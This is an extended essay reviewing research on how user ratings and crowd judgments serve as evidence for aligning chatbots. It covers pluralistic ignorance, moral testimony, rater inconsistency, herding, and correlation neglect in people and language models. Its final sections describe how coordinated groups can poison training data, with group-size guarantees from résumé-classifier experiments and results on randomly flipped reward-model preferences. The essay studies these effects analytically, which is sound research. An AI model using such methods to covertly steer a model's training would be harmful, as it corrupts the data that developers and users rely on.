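People sometimes follow a norm that most of them privately dislike, because each believes the others support it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student to be. The economist Timur Kuran studied a related behaviour, preference falsification, in which people misstate what they want because of social pressure.

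Kuran used models like this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In a simple version, ten citizens all dislike their government. One will protest alone. The second and third will each join once two people are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the ninth, who waits for eight. The tenth never joins. So only one person protests. But if the second citizen becomes willing to join a single protester, the third follows, then the fourth, and so on up to the ninth. This small change in one person raises visible opposition from 10% to 90%.

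A count of public statements can therefore badly misrepresent people's claims. The obvious remedy is to let people speak privately. Giving less weight to statements that agree would not help, because it can't recover a preference that nobody expressed. A thumbs-down in a private chat may be safer than a public complaint, though perhaps not for an employee whose company can read the logs.

Hidden dissent is less of a problem when a count is meant to establish whether a norm exists. If diners all tip and all believe that others expect it, Bicchieri's conditions can hold even if most of them wish the practice would end. A chatbot would be right to tell visitors that people there tip, but wrong to add that they approve of it. Claiming that they approve could also help keep an unpopular norm going. In a 2020 study, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most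 young married men in their Saudi Arabian sample supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many similar men agreed. Men who learned the true level of support became more willing to help their wives look for jobs.

### People who never speak

The people who give feedback on a system are seldom a fair sample of the people it affects. Waiters, for example, have a large stake in what a chatbot tells tourists about tipping, but few of them will ever ask it. In the jury theorems for people who vote their own interest, the correct answer depends on who belongs to the group, so a very large crowd of tourists could reliably find what suits tourists and still get the wrong answer for the city. Conitzer and colleagues start from the whole population of stakeholders, and note that some, such as small children, may need others to represent them. The rest could elect representatives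 or delegate their say to someone they trust.

This is a serious objection to assuming that a count of users fairly represents the people affected, but it does not support a discount for dependence. If wheelchair users make up 10% of the people affected and only 2% of those who respond, a survey statistician would normally count each of their responses five times. A discount for similar messages would instead reduce their weight.

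Organising can reduce the imbalance or increase it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little to lose. A few restaurant owners may therefore have more influence than thousands of diners. But a waiters' union could speak for people who never use the chatbot, and its members would probably all send the same message.

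## The case that headcounts should not settle values

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat, and 90% of earlier users approved of the answer that it is fine. If the developer treats those ratings as claims on how the chatbot should answer, it has learned how many people might object to a stricter answer. But the user asked what is right, and the number of users who approved may be poor evidence about that, even if they all decided independently.

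This objection concerns standards that could be correct even if few people followed them. It does not apply to norms that consist of what people do and expect, such as a city's tipping custom.

### What could make a moral answer correct

Jury theorems apply only to questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and the main views about morality differ on whether moral questions have one.

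- Realists hold that eating meat is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. A jury theorem could then apply, but only if people judge such questions better than a coin would.
- Constructivists hold that people create moral standards, for instance by agreement. If a society settled its standards before the vote, a majority can be evidence of what they imply about meat. If the vote itself creates the standard, the majority cannot be mistaken, so its size is not evidence of anything.
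- Simple subjectivists hold that a moral judgment only expresses the speaker's own attitude. As Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, points out, nobody would then have a reason to trust anyone else's. More sophisticated versions allow for moral truth and knowledge, so they raise the same question about competence as realism does.

Many moral questions also have a factual part. Users might judge well whether pigs suffer but badly how much that suffering matters.

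Users who judge independently can still judge badly, and if each is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a large group will almost always be wrong. A common cause may also have shaped everyone's values. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that challenge human values because of their evolutionary origins. For example, natural selection may have favoured people who cared more about relatives than strangers, whether or not they were right to. If so, a developer cannot recruit users who lack that influence. But the argument threatens philosophers' judgments as much as everyone else's, so it gives no reason to prefer theirs.

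### Explaining why people agree

In *Consensus Gentium*, Kelly (2011) uses the argument from widespread belief in God to develop a general test for when agreement supports a claim. It does so only if the claim's truth is part of the best explanation of why people agree. If ten people work through a difficult calculation and all get 138, the best explanation is that 138 is correct, unless nine of them copied from the tenth.

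A consensus can fail this test even if everyone in it is reasonable. Kelly imagines framing a butler so skilfully that the whole public has good grounds to think him guilty. Whoever framed him knows what produced the public's belief and so should give it no weight.

An unproven rival explanation can also weaken the evidence. Most people grew up eating meat and enjoy it, which could explain the 90% approval whether or not eating meat is wrong. If most meat-eaters agreed that factory farming is wrong, that would be better evidence, because their habits and tastes would incline them to accept it.

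Kelly also gives reasons to take crowds seriously. Suppose one person sees seven black marbles in ten draws from an urn, and another sees two in six. The first is better informed, but should still lower their estimate from 70% to about 56%, the share in all sixteen draws. The first person's evidence matters less as more people add their own draws. Kelly cites the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where contestants did much better by polling the studio audience than by phoning the friend they thought most likely to know.

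Those audiences answered independently, and the show had correct answers to compare with theirs. Kelly accepts that religious beliefs lack that independence. But a defender of common consent can reply that people who learned a belief from the same source could later have abandoned it, so we still need to explain why so many kept it. By the same reasoning, a moral belief that has survived a lot of criticism would have more support than one that few people have questioned.

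Linda Zagzebski's defence of common consent starts from trust instead of explanation, according to *Is the fact that other people believe in God a reason*. We could extend this to ethics and argue that anyone who trusts their own moral sense has some reason to trust other people's.

### Verdicts without reasons

A thumbs-down on a moral answer resembles what philosophers call pure moral testimony, a moral verdict given without reasons. Many of them think there is something wrong with relying on it. *A plea for moral deference* lists words they have used to describe doing so, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

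Hills argues that we should aim for moral understanding, which includes the ability to explain why something is wrong and to apply the reason to similar cases. Someone who knows only that eating pork is wrong cannot tell whether eating oysters is wrong too. Oysters may be fine if the reason is that pigs suffer, but may not be if the reason is a religious dietary law. Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person acts for the reasons that make it right. On this view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but the action lacks moral worth.

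Sarah McGrath argues that the oddness of moral deference poses a puzzle for moral realists. If there are moral facts like the facts of medicine, asking someone who knows them should seem as normal as asking a doctor. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference seems suspicious because it is usually deference to an equal, which would also seem suspicious on other subjects.

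Defenders of deference think critics exaggerate the problem. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and argues that he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives knowledge without understanding, but denies that ignoring reliable testimony would give us any more understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding if the speaker and listener cooperate. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects all the major arguments against moral testimony, including the one from understanding, but defends a moderate pessimism about it.

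Most of this debate is about how people should form their own moral views, so it does not show that other people's verdicts are worthless as evidence. Hills agrees that people with poor or biased judgment should sometimes defer. Paulina Sliwa, who defends moral deference, argues that deferring about eating meat seems wrong only because the question is so controversial that we can't expect to find a reliable person to ask, as with any controversial question. But a developer who counts votes on eating meat has the same difficulty, so this defence gives little support to headcounts.

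The lack of reasons also matters for training, because ratings about pork do not tell a reward model which reason to extend to oysters.

### Experts or the people affected

If different people's moral errors cancel out, a model trained on many people's moral judgments might judge better than most of those people. Karge describes a debate over whether such a model could have "moral expertise". Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that when reasonable people disagree, none of three leading methods gives enough reason to believe a morally controversial answer or makes it politically legitimate. The methods are crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written list of principles.

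Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that these methods put values into a model but do not determine who chooses them. Ethicists or the public could write the principles, and either could supply the ratings. This is a fair correction, but a developer who treats the public's ratings as the standard still needs a reason to think the ratings are right or have authority.

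One argument for asking the people affected is that they know their own interests, while experts may have biases that disadvantage some groups. Steingrüber and Baum answer that supporters of this argument must estimate how large the risk of expert bias is and show that a public vote avoids it.

They also find two problems with using jury theorems to support a public vote. First, the theorems would also apply to a vote among experts. Second, the theorems assume there is a correct answer, but many people favour a public vote because they doubt that moral truths exist or that anyone can establish them.

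A developer who is uncertain about morality can make a decision without counting how many people hold each view. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule, defended by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, that weighs each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and how much is at stake if it is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that eating meat is harmless, which would make a meal with meat 1 point better than one without, and a 10% chance that it is seriously wrong, which would make the meal 10 points worse. The expected value of eating meat is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the rule narrowly favours avoiding it. A view that few people hold can therefore determine the choice if the stakes are high enough, although someone still has to choose the probabilities and the points.

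Even if an answer is well supported, imposing it on people might not be justified. Steingrüber and Baum think a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces its user only if it is difficult for the user to buy meat another way. They therefore recommend safeguards against a single AI system becoming the standard.

### Ratings that express no settled view

A count of ratings may also fail to show what people value, whether or not their values are correct. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have no settled preference and give an answer because the task requires one. They tested this on the PRISM dataset, in which people scored chatbots' answers, and on the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests were.

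The team counted a rater as inconsistent if they scored two similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. Some of this is easy to explain, because people may reasonably give different answers different scores, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs that the team examined further had identical answers.

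In 44 of those cases, the same person had scored the same model's answer to the same prompt differently. One person rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real preference. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For instance, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Because the team selected these cases for their inconsistency, they illustrate the kinds of instability that occur but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

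In PluriHarms, the researchers compared pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning.

| Subject of the two requests | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points | Average harm score for each wording |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24% | 80 and 65 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22% | 48 and 49 |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6 and 6 |

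Individual raters were about equally unstable on the app and the reactor. Their swings cancelled out in the average for the app, but the wording moved the average for the reactor by 15 points, and adding raters would not correct that shift.

The team also measured inconsistency another way. It grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. In a simulation with panels of five, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11.

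However, a careful rater can look inconsistent on this measure. Someone who scores every request about self-harm at 90 shows no variation within the theme, while someone who scores a question about avoiding risks low and a request for methods high varies a lot. Yet when the researchers compared pairs of requests, they held that a stated safety purpose should lower the score. The filter may therefore favour people who treat whole topics as harmful, which would help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. Removing a random half of the raters would probably have changed some close verdicts too.

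However, most raters' scores varied less within a theme than chance would predict, which suggests that they had some structured views. Age, education and politics hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer could not remove inconsistent raters by excluding certain groups. The researchers suggest asking people to rate 5–8% of items twice, which would add roughly 5% to the cost. They leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

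These findings weaken the case for treating every rating as a claim, since someone who answers at random has not asked for anything. In choice-blindness experiments, people have defended choices they never made. But the clearest examples of missing preferences came from trivial exchanges such as greetings. On questions about values, raters more often seemed to respond to whichever consideration came to mind. The findings also don't show which values are correct, because a person with a firm prejudice could pass every test of consistency and someone still thinking through a hard question might fail.

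### Experts are a small crowd

The strongest reply to this case is that anyone who replaces the count with principles or expert judgment also relies on people, usually fewer of them and often with more in common. Ethicists read many of the same books, and as the philosophy students at Oxford and Harvard showed, a department can strongly influence its students' views.

Suppose eleven ethicists are each right 70% of the time about some kind of moral question. If they judge independently, their majority is right 92% of the time. A majority of 199 independent members of the public would do equally well if each were right 55% of the time. If the ethicists all follow one teacher who is no better than they are, their majority is right only 70% of the time, and a majority of 27 independent members of the public, at 55% each, would match it. But if each member of the public were right 45% of the time,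 the majority of 199 would be right only 8% of the time. To choose between the ethicists and the public, we would need to know how competent each group is, and agreement within a group does not prove its competence.

In Ghafouri and colleagues' study, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which ones people ought to find more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree. Delphi's developers trained their model on crowdsourced moral judgments partly because they thought scientists alone should not impose their values on a system.

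A written principle has one advantage over a bare count, in that outsiders can examine the reasons for it. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining the two. A developer could ask the public which considerations bear on eating meat, then let experts add any the public missed or veto some of them. The additions and vetoes would still come from a small group, but the public could challenge them if the developer published the reasons for each.

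## Does influence between people make crowds less accurate?

Jury theorems show how much dependence a crowd could have and still be accurate, but not how people respond when they learn what others think. To find out, experimenters have asked people factual questions, shown them other people's answers and let them revise their own. Early results seemed to show that influence makes crowds less accurate, but later results showed that it can also make them more accurate.

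### More alike, but no less accurate

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in groups of twelve, each in a separate cubicle, and answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth. Between estimates, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the other two.

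When students saw other people's estimates, their own became much more alike, but the group became no more accurate. They also grew more confident than students who saw no one else's estimates. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the group's estimates. The smaller side, whether those who guessed too high or those who guessed too low, had about one member fewer than without influence, out of a possible six.

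Lorenz and colleagues concluded that even mild influence can undermine a crowd. But their results also imply that individuals improved, because of an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity.

Error here means the squared distance from the truth, and diversity means the average squared distance of the guesses from the group's average. Suppose waiters earn $12 an hour and three users guess the wage.

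| Guesses | Error of the average | Diversity | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4, $10, $16 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| $7, $10, $13 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| $9, $10, $11 | 4 | 0.7 | 4.7 |

As the guesses converge, the average stays $2 too low while the typical user gets much closer to the truth. If diversity falls and the crowd's error doesn't change, individual error has to fall. Simon Farrell reanalysed the Zurich data in 2011 and confirmed that individual error had fallen.

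So the loss of diversity didn't make the crowd's average worse, but it made the crowd's answers less useful as a warning that the average could be wrong. A developer who saw the first row would know that users were unsure, but one who saw the last row would probably feel certain that the answer lay between $9 and $11.

### When the average improves

In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures and estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, then revised their estimates twice. Some worked alone. The others belonged to networks of 40 and saw the average estimate of their connections. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in centralised ones a single person had far more than the rest.

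Across 13 decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The group's average also became about 10% more accurate, and its median about 12%. In the centralised networks, the group improved if the central person's first estimate lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and got worse otherwise.

The decentralised groups improved because people who started out more accurate changed their estimates less. Suppose a waiter guesses that the pay is $13 and a tourist guesses $7, when it is actually $12. If both move to the midpoint, their average remains $10. But if the waiter puts 80% of the weight on their own guess and the tourist puts 40% on theirs, their guesses become $11.80 and $10.60, and the average rises to $11.20.

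Becker and colleagues think the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. The group's error did fall slightly there, though partly by accident. Most students guessed too low, but a few guessed so high that the average was far above the truth (838 murders, when there were 198). Showing students this average pulled their low guesses up.

Even in a decentralised network, the average may not improve. In Becker's later experiment on financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate but the group's average hardly changed.

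### How first guesses change the effect of a leader

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, show that the effect of centralisation also depends on how people's first guesses are distributed. They reanalysed four experiments, including the Zurich experiment and Becker's, with 2,885 participants in total.

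In one model, a randomly chosen person gets extra influence. This usually makes the group's estimate less accurate if first guesses are spread evenly around the truth, because averaging then cancels less of that person's error. It can help if a few guesses are far too high. Suppose waiters earn $12, nine users guess $10, and a tenth misplaces a decimal point and guesses $200. The average is $29. If one of the nine has a third of the influence and the other users share the rest equally, the group's estimate falls to about $24, which is closer to the truth.

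The data fitted this pattern, as groups were more likely to improve after interacting when their first estimates were skewed. Decentralised influence produced smaller errors than centralised influence when a bell curve fitted the first estimates better than a skewed curve, and the reverse was true when the skewed curve fitted better. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2012 modelling paper, had already called the question of whether influence helps or harms "ill-defined" because the answer depends on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy.

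This is a weak argument for giving a developer's favourite users more influence. The model counts how often a leader brings the group closer to the truth, not how much harm the leader does when wrong. One time in ten, the leader in the example would be the person who said $200, and the group's estimate would jump to $86. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the results can change with the measure of error. A developer could also take the median of the first guesses, which is $10 and doesn't require a leader.

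Most of this evidence concerns numerical estimates, whereas a thumbs-up is a choice between two options. In such a choice, errors in opposite directions can't cancel, and confidence is a less reliable guide to who is right. In 2012 the psychologist Asher Koriat found that the more confident of two people tended to be right on questions that most people get right, and wrong on questions that most people get wrong. If confident people persuade the others, talking would entrench a popular mistake. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* similarly warns about letting people exchange answers repeatedly before important decisions. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, which collected over 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people, social influence led to herding that made the crowd less accurate on some questions but not all.

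### Herding in downloads and ratings

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied herding where there was no correct answer. In an experiment published in 2006, 14,341 people visited a website where they could play, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were divided at random among eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

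Showing listeners download counts made the popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity. One song that ranked 26th among people choosing independently finished first in one group that saw the counts and 40th in another. The best-liked songs rarely did badly and the least-liked rarely did well, but most of the others could finish at almost any rank.

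Berg's urn, in which each vote makes the next one more likely to match it, behaves similarly. Two identical crowds can end up with very different vote shares because of who happened to vote first. Popularity is therefore a noisy guide to what a crowd would have chosen independently. *A normative theory of luck* adds that when influence is strong, more popular items can even be worse.

Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the song download data in 2012 and found that download counts affected which songs people played, but had little effect on whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. So people may not have been pretending to like the popular songs, and a low count could mean only that few people had tried the song. Similarly, in a list of suggested chatbot answers sorted by votes, the answers at the bottom may have few votes because hardly anyone read them.

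Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured the effect of a single vote in an experiment published in 2013. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a news-discussion site to receive one upvote, one downvote or no added vote.

The first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was on average 25% higher than that of an untouched comment. Planted downvotes also attracted more downvotes, but other readers offset them with extra upvotes, so final scores did not fall. The herding appeared in discussions of politics, business and culture, but not economics or general news.

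Because the researchers assigned the votes at random, the quality of the comments can't explain the difference. A reader who saw the inflated score couldn't tell how many of the upvotes were reactions to earlier ones. By comparison, the Zurich students' estimates converged, but everyone's first estimate was still on record.

### Do people allow for repeated sources?

Influence would do less harm if people recognised when several opinions came from one source and discounted them. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested this in experiments published in 2019, using a task with an exact answer. Participants estimated an unknown number from the guesses of four equally reliable computers. Some saw the four guesses directly. Others saw the first computer's guess and three reports, each averaging that guess with one of the other three.

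Suppose the computers guess 20, 10, 10 and 10. The best estimate is their average, 12.5. A participant in the second group sees 20, 15, 15 and 15, and could recover the original guesses with simple arithmetic. Averaging the reports directly gives 16.25, because the first computer's guess gets a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4.

Many participants made this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, while others fully corrected for the overlap. Most participants had the mathematical skill to correct for it. The mistake became much less common when the experimenters drew attention to the original guesses, which suggests that people often fail to notice the problem rather than lack the ability to solve it.

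In 2019, Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found a similar failure with news stories. Participants who read several articles that agreed with one another were as confident in the conclusion when all the articles relied on one primary source as when each had its own. This "illusion of consensus" appeared even in people who had just said that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

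Later work suggests that people are not quite so careless. Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes argued in 2022 that participants in earlier studies may have doubted that the supposedly separate sources were independent. When the researchers made the independence clear, people trusted those sources more than a single repeated one.

*Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2025) measured which sources 465 participants preferred and how much those sources changed their beliefs. Participants imagined investigating a warehouse fire that one expert had already blamed on arson. They could choose a second expert who had read the first report or one who had not. Most preferred the one who had not, especially if both candidates would examine the same evidence as the first expert. But when participants read both candidates' reports,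 their belief in arson changed by about the same amount after each.

The design may explain part of this result, because everyone read both reports and had to judge the second as if they had not seen the first. Still, the result fits Yousif and colleagues' finding that people can value independence in principle but fail to apply it. Pilditch and colleagues also report that people tend to miss the redundancy when sources share evidence, but judge the effect of a shared background more accurately.

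### Do language models allow for them?

Developers increasingly use language models to sort through evidence and user feedback, so the same question applies to the models. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical copies from different outlets. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

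| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The note had little effect on the two smaller models, which treated copies as confirmation, and too much effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three copies of a report provide no more evidence than the report itself, so the note should have brought acceptance back to about 64%. Instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims and almost none of the true ones. When Metales and colleagues allowed it to answer "unsure", it did so for every claim that came with the note.

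All four are small or older models, and newer ones do better at least when they have the relevant numbers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built puzzles with two sources that each issued three reports. Every report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how the reports were related, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly. If the three reports from one source agree, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that they are right depends on the correlation between them:

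| Correlation between one source's reports | Probability that three agreeing reports are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% |

Telling a model to count each source once is right only for the last row. When the correlation was 0, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction exactly in all 744 puzzles, and their answers got worse. The size of the loss implies that their answers were almost exactly right without it. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when they were copies.

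Models don't always use information about independence when they weigh reports less formally. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, ran 13 models on scenarios with conflicting reports and varied whether the reports rested on separate evidence. This shifted the choices of GPT-5.4 by 70 percentage points and those of Claude Opus 4.7 by 55, but those of GPT-6 Sol by less than one. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better track record. The scenarios had no single correct answer, so ignoring independence was not necessarily a mistake, but a developer can't assume that a newer model will give it more weight.

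Two other studies give mixed evidence on whether models discount repetition. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found across twelve models that repeated evidence has a less than proportional effect, which could reflect some discounting. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that repeating an assertion can put as much pressure on a model as several distinct speakers do. A complaint that users have pasted a hundred times could therefore carry much more weight than it should when a model summarises user feedback.

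### Should users see each other's ratings?

For factual questions, the experiments support asking users before showing them anyone else's answer. Their errors are then more likely to cancel out, and the spread of answers still shows how unsure they are. Users can then see the other answers and revise their own, which will often make each user more accurate. The Delphi method, a forecasting technique in which people exchange anonymous estimates over several rounds, works roughly like this. A developer who keeps both sets of answers can check whether the exchange made the crowd more accurate or only more confident.

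A running total that users see before they vote is harder to justify, because it gives the earliest voters extra influence without any sign that they know more. Most chatbots avoid this problem because their thumbs up and down ratings are private. Public forums and leaderboards usually show the total before people vote, so their totals are weaker evidence than the same number of private ratings.

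Hiding users' ratings from each other can't remove a bias they already share. Isch and Centola (2026), in *Experimental Evidence That Social Learning in Structured Information-Sharing Networks Corrects Anchoring Bias*, studied people whose estimates had been pulled towards an irrelevant starting number. Exchanging estimates in a network corrected the bias, while people who worked alone showed no change. If an out-of-date article has misled most users about waiters' pay, the few who know better can't correct the others when ratings are private.

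Private ratings make it easier to disagree with an apparent majority, but when the ratings express what people want, privacy also prevents people with the same problem from finding each other. A wheelchair user who privately asks a chatbot to mention steps may never learn that nine others have asked for the same thing. A developer could first collect requests privately, to learn what people wanted before they heard from others, and then publish the requests so that people could discuss them and organise.

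## How far can a small group move a trained model?

Once users can find one another, some may agree on what to report. A restaurant owners' association might ask 100 members to give the same answer about tipping a low rating, while millions of other people rate the chatbot honestly. Most of those honest ratings have nothing to do with tipping, so they may not outweigh the association's. In experiments, a few hundred coordinated ratings have changed a small model's answers on a narrow topic, but it took tens of thousands to weaken what a model learns across all topics.

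### Algorithmic collective action

People sometimes coordinate the data they give a company to steer its model. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on data strikes and other ways for users to gain leverage through their data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of it in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). They had in mind gig workers with a legitimate interest in how a platform's software treats them, but the same mathematics applies to a group that wants to mislead.

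In this setup, a share α of the people who supply data belong to a group. Each member adds the same signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and attaches the label the group wants, such as "software developer". A company then trains a model on everyone's data. The group's success rate S is how often the trained model gives that label to new data containing the signal.

Suppose the model learns to predict the most common label for each kind of input. When it meets a résumé with the signal, the only relevant examples are the group's and any others that happen to contain the same signal. The group therefore has to outweigh only those other examples, not the whole dataset. For a perfectly trained model, the guarantee is

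S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ · Δ.

Here ξ is the share of other people's data that contains the signal, and Δ is the largest lead any rival label has over the group's label in those data. In the worst case Δ is 1, and the following group sizes guarantee 90% success.

| Share of other people's data with the signal | Group size that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
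| 0.01% | 0.1% |

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a language model that predicted each person's skills. A group that could change both its text and its labels gained consistent control of the predictions with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 résumés used for training, or under 0.5%. A group that could change only its text needed about 10% of the résumés in its target category, or 1% to 5% of the dataset, and even then could not reliably control the model's top prediction. A chatbot's users fall between these cases, because they choose their prompts and ratings but not the answers they rate.

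Two findings are inconvenient for developers. Longer training made the model easier to steer, because a well-trained model picks up even rare patterns. Randomising some of the other labels also helped the group that could change only its text, because it weakened the patterns competing with the group's signal. Careless ratings from many honest users may therefore make it easier for a coordinated group to steer the model.

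Organising a group is still hard, because people who stay out can share the benefits. Suppose taking part costs each restaurant owner a tenth of what complete success would be worth, and owners who stay out still get 80% of the benefit. Joining is then worthwhile only if the group already succeeds more than half the time. One person with many accounts doesn't face this problem.

### When a larger group does worse

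Members of a group may also misunderstand what they are supposed to do. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, extended the guarantee to cover this. Let α₁ be the share of people who follow the group's instructions and α₂ the share who try to but get them wrong. The guarantee becomes

S ≥ 1 − (α₂/α₁) · ξ₂ · Δ₂ − ((1 − α₁ − α₂)/α₁) · ξ · Δ.

The new term measures the damage from members' mistakes. It is large when many members make mistakes, their data often contain the group's signal (ξ₂), and those data favour a different label (Δ₂).

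Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with 20,000 training résumés. In a group of about 100, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as more members used the wrong character and attached a random label. A group of about 50 in which 10% made these mistakes succeeded more often than a group of about 100 in which 40% made them.

About 60 members of the larger group followed the instructions correctly, compared with 45 in the smaller group. The larger group's other members therefore seem to have hurt its effort, probably because the model treated their characters as similar to the right one and learned the wrong labels from them. When members got the character wrong but the label right, groups of 100 or more lost much less.

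Similarity between reports reduces the evidence they provide but increases their influence on a model. If a hundred people copy one rating, for example, they may supply no more evidence than one person, but they can move a model further than a hundred people who each object to something different.

A rival group can cancel this influence. In earlier simulations by Karan and colleagues, two groups that used the same signal to promote different labels both did much worse. If a waiters' union praised the tipping answer that restaurant owners were marking down, each group would weaken the other's influence. Millions of ratings about recipes or computer code would not weaken it in the same way.

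### Errors scattered across all topics

The résumé experiments used models that sort text into categories. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) studied reward models instead. Wu took a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons between chatbot answers and reversed some of the choices at random before training.

Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by the average gap between the scores of the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. Halving this gap required reversing about 16% of the choices for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one, or roughly 26,000 and 52,000 comparisons. Yet scores on the usual test, which checks how often a reward model picks the answer people preferred, hardly changed. The table gives results for the smaller model.

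| Choices reversed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs ranked differently from the undamaged model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the score gap is log(80/20), or about 1.39. If someone reverses a random 20% of the choices, A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the gap shrinks by almost half, to about 0.75. A still scores higher, so a test that checks only which answer is ahead would not detect the change.

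The effect also depended on which comparisons were reversed. Reversing the 30% with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu suggests that a reward model learns most from close comparisons.

These results show how many careless errors a reward model can tolerate, but they don't test how well it resists a group with a goal. Random reversals push different answers in different directions, so they mostly weaken the model's preferences instead of replacing them with new ones. The larger model tolerated about twice as many errors, and commercial reward models are usually larger still, so they may tolerate more.

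Large errors can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated answers. Someone found the bug only months after release, by inspecting the data by hand. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

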